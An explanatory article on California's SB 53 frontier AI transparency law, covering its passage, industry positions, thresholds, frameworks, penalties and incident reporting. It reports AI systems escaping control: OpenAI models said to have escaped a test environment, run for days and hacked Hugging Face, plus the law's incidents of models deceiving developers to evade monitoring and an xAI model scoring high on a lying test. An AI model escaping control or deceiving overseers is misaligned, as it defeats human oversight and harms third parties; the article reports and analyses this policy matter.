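# California SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act: how it passed and what it requires

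## How did SB 53 become law, and who supported or opposed it?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of AI models trained with the most computing power to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. Every developer above the law's computing threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents. These developers may not retaliate against certain safety staff who raise safety concerns, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from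 the largest developers. The law does not require models to pass a safety test, and it does not let officials block a release.

A state law on frontier AI matters more in California than it would elsewhere because so many leading developers have their headquarters there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to regulate these companies. The federal government had largely declined to act.

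### Foundation models, training compute and voluntary safety plans

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed to produce many kinds of output, and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models, but a program that only recommends films is not. To train a foundation model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations).

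SB 53 draws its line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to get through that many. A foundation model above the line is a frontier model. (One legislative analysis glosses FLOP as operations per second, which is a measure of how fast a machine runs. The statute counts the total.)

SB 53 measures models by the computation used to train them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which handled the bill in the Legislature's lower house, reasoned that progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources for training, so the most capable models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computation. The committee also recognized a weakness in this approach, because as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computation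 to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

Leading developers had written safety plans before any statute required them. Anthropic (2025), the maker of Claude, pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models grow more capable, and to the "system cards" that document each model's abilities and limits. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also publicly committed to testing their models for safety. These measures were voluntary, and before SB 53 made safety plans mandatory, a company under competitive pressure could weaken or abandon its plan.

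### The veto of SB 1047 and the California Report

In 2024, Wiener had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these rules. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30% for repeat offenses.

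Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, passed the Legislature with broad support but met widespread opposition outside it. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations registered against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, shared the industry's worries about innovation. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to Wiener, has the word "OPPOSE" in its subject line.

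Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's use of cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any replacement to rest on empirical analysis of where the technology was going. In a release from Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

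SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's main objection to the bill he vetoed, because it also selects models by training compute. It then reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill in how much it requires of the developers it covers.

Along with the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but proposed the principle "trust but verify". The group argued that developers know the most about their models' risks, so the state should make that knowledge public, and it cited the tobacco industry's concealment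 of what it knew about smoking and cancer as a warning. It said that developers should have to report harmful incidents and that users should be able to report them too. It also favored independent evaluation and suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to conduct that breaks a company's own safety policy but not the law. Finally, it warned against using company size to decide which developers the rules cover, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model.

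### From whistleblower bill to transparency law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Through the spring, the bill contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both salvaged from SB 1047. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May. Accounts of the law's passage often cite that unanimous vote, but the bill had no disclosure rules at the time.

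The new provisions arrived on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's report. As Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report critical incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill even stricter. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the additions, including yearly outside audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent threat, and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over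 Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies define their own protocols, make them public "and then they will have to follow them."

The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills move on. The committee passed it with amendments on 29 August. By the 2 September version, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million (California Legislature, 2025). A much larger rewrite followed on 5 September. The table compares the July text, with the committee's additions, with the text that Newsom signed.

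| | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the full duties; lighter duties below it |
| Models covered | Foundation models of any large developer, including those below the compute threshold | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Power over definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
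| Casualties that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Almost every change in the table favors the companies. The exception is the change to the casualty figure, which seems to have begun when Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener at a hearing where he had got the number 100. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press.

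The lower number has less effect than it appears to, because the definition also narrowed. The 8 July text covered a model able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help no longer counts, regardless of how many people it kills. The enacted text also requires the harm to come from a single incident, whereas the July text included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

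The rewrite was so extensive that the Assembly sent the bill back to Bauer-Kahan's committee, as she explained at the start of the hearing in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved it 12 to 1 on 11 September. The full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate concurred 29 to 8 on 13 September.

Newsom justified signing SB 53 largely by pointing to federal inaction. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the working group's report a roadmap and presented the law as a blueprint for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". He added that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, California should align its own rules with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements.

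### What the companies and investors wanted

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the rewrite. It had given SB 1047 only cautious support, but it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Its main argument was that, without minimum legal requirements, competition would give developers of increasingly powerful models growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It said such requirements would let developers compete while staying open about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic was not a neutral party, since it already published the kinds of documents the bill required and, according to Mebust, had given Wiener's office technical help.

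Anthropic endorsed the bill with reservations and would have preferred federal rules. It accepted the compute threshold as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed, a power the amendments had just taken away from the Attorney General.

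Later accounts disagree over whether OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 or merely failed to support it. The best evidence of its position is a letter that Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, sent to Newsom on 11 August. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Lehane did not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto. He recommended that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or had entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. He noted that OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign the European code and had committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing.

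OpenAI was therefore asking for a way to avoid state rules, one it was about to qualify for. The public would have had less access to developers' disclosures. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, developers make their disclosures under the European regime privately, to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires publication. It is accurate to say that OpenAI did not support the bill, but "lobbied against" is fair only if it means lobbying to make the state's requirements avoidable. OpenAI does not appear among the registered opponents in the committee's September analysis, and nothing in its letter resembles the flat opposition of 2024.

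OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork drawn from some 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety, and argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while their American rivals struggled with them. The enacted law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reports. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased with this "critical path toward harmonization". By August 2026, after cybersecurity incidents of its own, the company was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

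Meta, which had launched a political fund to resist AI regulation, called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Google took no public position. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz openly criticized the law. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, conceded that some provisions took account of startups, but objected that the law regulates how companies develop the technology and so risks "squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest firms (Lima-Strong 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). That objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The firm also argued that state AI bills, including California's, risk exceeding the constitutional limits on a state's power to regulate interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety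 bill SB 53*.

### The trade associations' letter

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the fullest case against the bill. Their formal position was "oppose unless amended", and the California Legislature (2025) reprinted their joint letter in its analysis for the Assembly floor vote.

The associations argued that the bill should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and they could cite the governor's own experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The Legislature partly conceded the point in a finding in the enacted text, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), which says that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that lawmakers may then need to act again. The associations overstated the gap in coverage, though, because a frontier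 developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

Their argument about secrecy was weaker. They objected to sending the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, citing the working group's advice to take care when disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But the passage they quoted is about how widely to disclose specific, unfixed flaws. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, and the law restricts which officials may see them. It is still reasonable to worry about whether a state emergency agency can keep such material safe from hackers.

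In the rest of the letter, the associations objected to the bill's burdens on companies. They thought existing whistleblower law was sufficient, feared a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and doubted that a company would know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. SB 53 partly addresses the 15-day concern, since a developer can amend its report later.

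### The groups behind the bill

Three organizations sponsored SB 53: Encode, a youth-led nonprofit; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. The committee's analysis lists supporters well beyond AI-safety groups, including the state's labor federation, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California.

Supporters wanted different things from the law. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it absurd that companies warning of catastrophe faced "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops. A coalition letter to Newsom compared AI with social media, where basic rules had come too late for children. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) emphasized public access to computing power at least as much as rules for AI companies.

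Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project made the argument that best fits the law as enacted. He told the San Francisco Public Press that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so the sensible first step is "evidence-generating policy" that makes companies produce information now to guide later rules.

### Did the amendments give industry what it wanted?

The widely copied headline of *California's newly signed AI law* said that the law gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted. The article described a shift from mandatory safety testing to "voluntary disclosure". Disclosure is in fact compulsory, with penalties for noncompliance, but the table above offers plenty of evidence for the headline's claim. In its September analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee wrote that amendments made since its July vote had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

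How the changes came about is unclear. Mebust attributed them to discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener, interviewed on 17 September, could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had asked for which edit.

The loss of the audits probably matters most. The working group had asked for trust and verification, and outside audits were the bill's most direct means of verification. The enacted law also gives the state no right to read what a company redacts from its published plan. Checking now depends largely on employees who come forward and outsiders who read the documents closely. The change on stolen weights also drew sharp criticism. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute argued that theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it leaves the entire model insecure, which is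 what leads to injuries. Woodside, whose group sponsored the bill, explained that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

SB 53's fines, which reach at most $1 million, punish a developer for failing to publish, to report or to follow its own plan. The law creates no new liability for harm, which is a real limit. The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum fine by 50 victims and arrived at $20,000 per life. This common criticism mistakenly treats the fine as a penalty for deaths.

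The industry lobby's behavior is evidence against the charge. The three associations still opposed the bill in their letter on the 5 September text, which already included nearly all the concessions. They did not get the 60-day correction period or the removal of the whistleblower section, and companies must still justify their redactions. Lima-Strong reports that the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association later urged a veto. OpenAI did not get the general exemption it wanted. Most of the companies' representatives would have preferred no law, even though the final version was far less burdensome than the one they faced in July.

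Wiener acknowledged that the bill was mild, calling it "very light touch" at the September hearing. Diane Dixon, a Republican member of the committee, asked him there how lawmakers could be sure they would not stifle innovation. He replied that a serious accident in an unregulated industry would bring a far harsher reaction. Dixon voted for the bill. In that answer, Wiener gave a reason why a modest law might be better than none, but he did not explain why this one had to lose its audits, which would not have begun for more than four years.

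### CalCompute

CalCompute, the oldest part of the bill, was enacted mostly as a plan. Wiener promoted it as a public computing cluster at the University of California that would give startups and academic researchers free or cheap access to hardware that large developers can afford. The enacted section creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, but it operates only if the Legislature appropriates money for it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million. Newsom's signature by itself created neither the cluster nor a budget for designing one, although several news reports in September 2025 announced that California was creating a public AI cloud.

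## Which developers are covered, what must they publish, and what if they break their own rules?

SB 53 classifies developers first by the computing power used to train their models and then by revenue. Only companies that exceed both thresholds have the law's main duty, which is to follow a published safety plan, and each company decides almost entirely for itself what to promise in that plan.

### Frontier models and frontier developers

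Three definitions in the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), determine whom the law covers. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

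The compute total includes the original training run and everything the developer does to the model afterward, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results). These later stages can push a model over the line. Engineers estimate the compute of the original run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

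The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to run through the model and about four more to work out how the weights should change. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters, all of them in use, on 30 trillion tokens:

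6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is 10% below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer that planned both stages from the start would have been a frontier developer from the first day of training, because the definition includes computing power that the developer "intends to use".

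A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer, since the definition is based on the computing power the developer itself used. The revenue test, by contrast, counts the whole corporate group's revenue from any line of business, but not investment. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing could therefore train the most powerful model in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

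The leading AI companies have acted as if SB 53 applies to them, although some summaries of the law wrongly state that no existing model qualifies. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2026 that the company was confident it complied with SB 53, and Anthropic wrote a framework specifically for the law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Those five are a reasonable working list of large frontier developers, though a company can publish a framework without being legally required to.

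The number of covered models is harder to establish. SB 53 creates no public register of them, and developers do not have to disclose a model's training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

The Legislature expected these definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update all three. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition where that suits SB 53's purposes. It should also favor definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The current threshold is fairly easy to apply before training, because a developer can plan its compute in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

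The Department can only advise, and the Legislature must pass a bill to change anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists this limit among the law's defects as a national model, but notes that legislatures like California's pass hundreds of standalone bills a year. The Department's list also omits the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what the required safety documents cover.

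### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The "work" includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

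- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes three kinds of risk from the definition. The first is risk from information that a model gives out, if the public could already get much the same information somewhere other than from a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's instructions for a weapon on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives them too. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

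This is a narrow definition of AI risk. It would not cover a chatbot that contributed to one user's suicide, or biased hiring software. Investors' losses in a stock market crash would not count either, because the law does not treat lost equity value as property damage.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

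1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices;
2. setting the thresholds that show when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
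5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

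The list is broad but sets no minimum for any item. Developers must have thresholds, but the list doesn't set their level. They must also address the use of outside assessors, though they don't have to hire any. On the text alone, a developer might satisfy this fifth item by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This prevents a company from dropping a promise without ever disclosing it, but the change can take effect before the public learns of it, and the new version may be weaker than the old one.

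### Transparency reports

The framework describes a company's general approach, while a transparency report concerns one model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives only the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

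A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how much third-party evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, as the leading companies were already doing.

A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, but the framework must still address the risks of using it.

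The need for a new report can also depend on whether a modification is "substantial", which the developer judges by criteria in its own framework. Google's update to the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model on 12 February 2026 shows the difficulty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and was covered by that model's evaluations. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Gallagher was holding Google to its own framework,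 not to SB 53, but the same kind of judgment determines when the law requires a new report.

### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. On its face, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the documents that SB 53 requires.

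The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim would not be protected. The California Legislature listed this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Officials have no routine right to read it, but it could be evidence if the state later sues.

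### How a company's plan becomes binding

SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. Instead, it penalizes a large frontier developer for breaking the framework that the developer wrote.

In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The worst xAI faced then was criticism, but a large frontier developer that broke such a promise in its SB 53 framework today would be breaking the law.

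The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, when a large frontier developer

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the California Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold also have legal duties, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to meet them. Some summaries still cite the $10 million maximum from the July 2025 draft, which is not in the enacted text. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a long-running failure might cost a developer $1 million or many times that.

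Even several such penalties would be small for these companies. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises could hurt it more than the fines, though that harm is hard to measure.

A more serious problem is that the law discourages specific promises. A commitment to "considering appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to pause development under defined conditions. Gallagher argues that Anthropic responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defined tiers of risk but, by Gallagher's account, attached no binding mitigations to them. The detailed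 policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher works for a critic of the companies, and a firm could have legitimate reasons to keep a legal document separate from a policy it revises often, but the incentive is still real. Defenders of SB 53's approach argue that lawmakers would write worse rules. According to Gallagher, policy analyst Dean Ball considers the lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

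### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the mechanism came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its published safety plan, the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework, and therefore SB 53. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with High cyber capability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to protect against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

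OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards for models used inside the company. OpenAI said it had meant that the safeguards were necessary only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards were not required.

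Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the documents ambiguous. He wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

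OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some support. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The rest of OpenAI's case is weaker, because on its own reading an important safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, a capability it could not reliably detect. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that it had no robust way to measure this capability and relied on substitute tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy as a research subject for which the company was still developing evaluations.

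OpenAI was also inconsistent about similar uncertainties. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy. According to its system card, federal testers saw the model still finding new results after "tens of hours of analysis" on cyber tasks. That is a reason to doubt the substitute tests, though it does not prove long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI also concedes in the card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been an adequate safeguard against these risks, so its defense depends almost entirely on its interpretation.

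Under SB 53, the allegation raises separate legal questions about whether OpenAI's statements about compliance were wrong and whether it failed to comply with its framework. The good-faith exception might protect the statements, but it does not excuse a failure to comply. To find such a failure, a court would have to decide what the framework required and establish that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had published to satisfy SB 53. In Nolan's account, OpenAI defended its reading of the framework and did not claim that the law left it free to ignore the framework.

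The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The issue came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, noted that these models had reportedly operated independently for days, which seems to be the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had concluded was absent in February. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now.

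Johnston and Calvin also thought the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for argument, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

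In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, though the complaint also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like an SB 53 claim.

### How good are the frameworks?

Even perfect compliance would achieve little if developers made only weak commitments in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that companies were publishing and updating their frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who had the authority to decide. The institute judged Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and credited the company with committing to third-party audits. SB 53 permits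 all three weaknesses because it requires a framework to cover thresholds, third parties and governance, but does not require numerical thresholds, independent audits or a named decision-maker.

Publication at least lets outsiders make such comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public scoring can push companies to improve, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. It also argues that repeated scoring would show whether an update made a framework better or worse.

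In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advise California on implementing SB 53. They say the state's early choices about which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be will shape its management of AI risk for years. Like Thomas Woodside, they value the law for the evidence it can produce, since acting too early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed.

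Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. The enacted law relies much more on trust than on verification. It does not require audits, and the Department of Technology can propose new definitions of who is covered but cannot demand a more detailed framework. The report also calls for a stronger system of evaluation and says that SB 53 should not be the last word.

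On 18 November 2026, Newsom's administration announced a state report that goes further than SB 53 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the Legislature agrees, companies will have to meet state standards as well as follow the safety rules they write for themselves.

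## What must be reported to the state, and which whistleblowers are protected?

SB 53 requires companies to give some information only to the state. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large frontier developers must also send it summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. The law also protects certain employees who disclose dangers or violations. The first serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems and the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

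### Critical safety incidents

Under the enacted text, reproduced by AGORA, a critical safety incident occurs when

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

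Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception rule can apply before anyone is harmed. If a developer loses control of a model but regains it before anyone is harmed, it doesn't have to report the incident unless the model also used deception. The definition covers unreleased models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

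Under the enacted text, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring can report long after the incident without breaking the rule. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours. The California report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the developer can amend it as it learns more. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

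A developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, when an incident creates an immediate danger that someone will die or be seriously hurt. This faster deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. SB 53 sets no deadline for reporting a loss of control that seems likely to injure people if the model has not yet hurt anyone or deceived the developer.

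### Confidential reports and internal use

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports through a secure portal, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also use it, which is useful because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

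Large frontier developers must also use the portal to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about the model during that time. However, SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessments or test the model.

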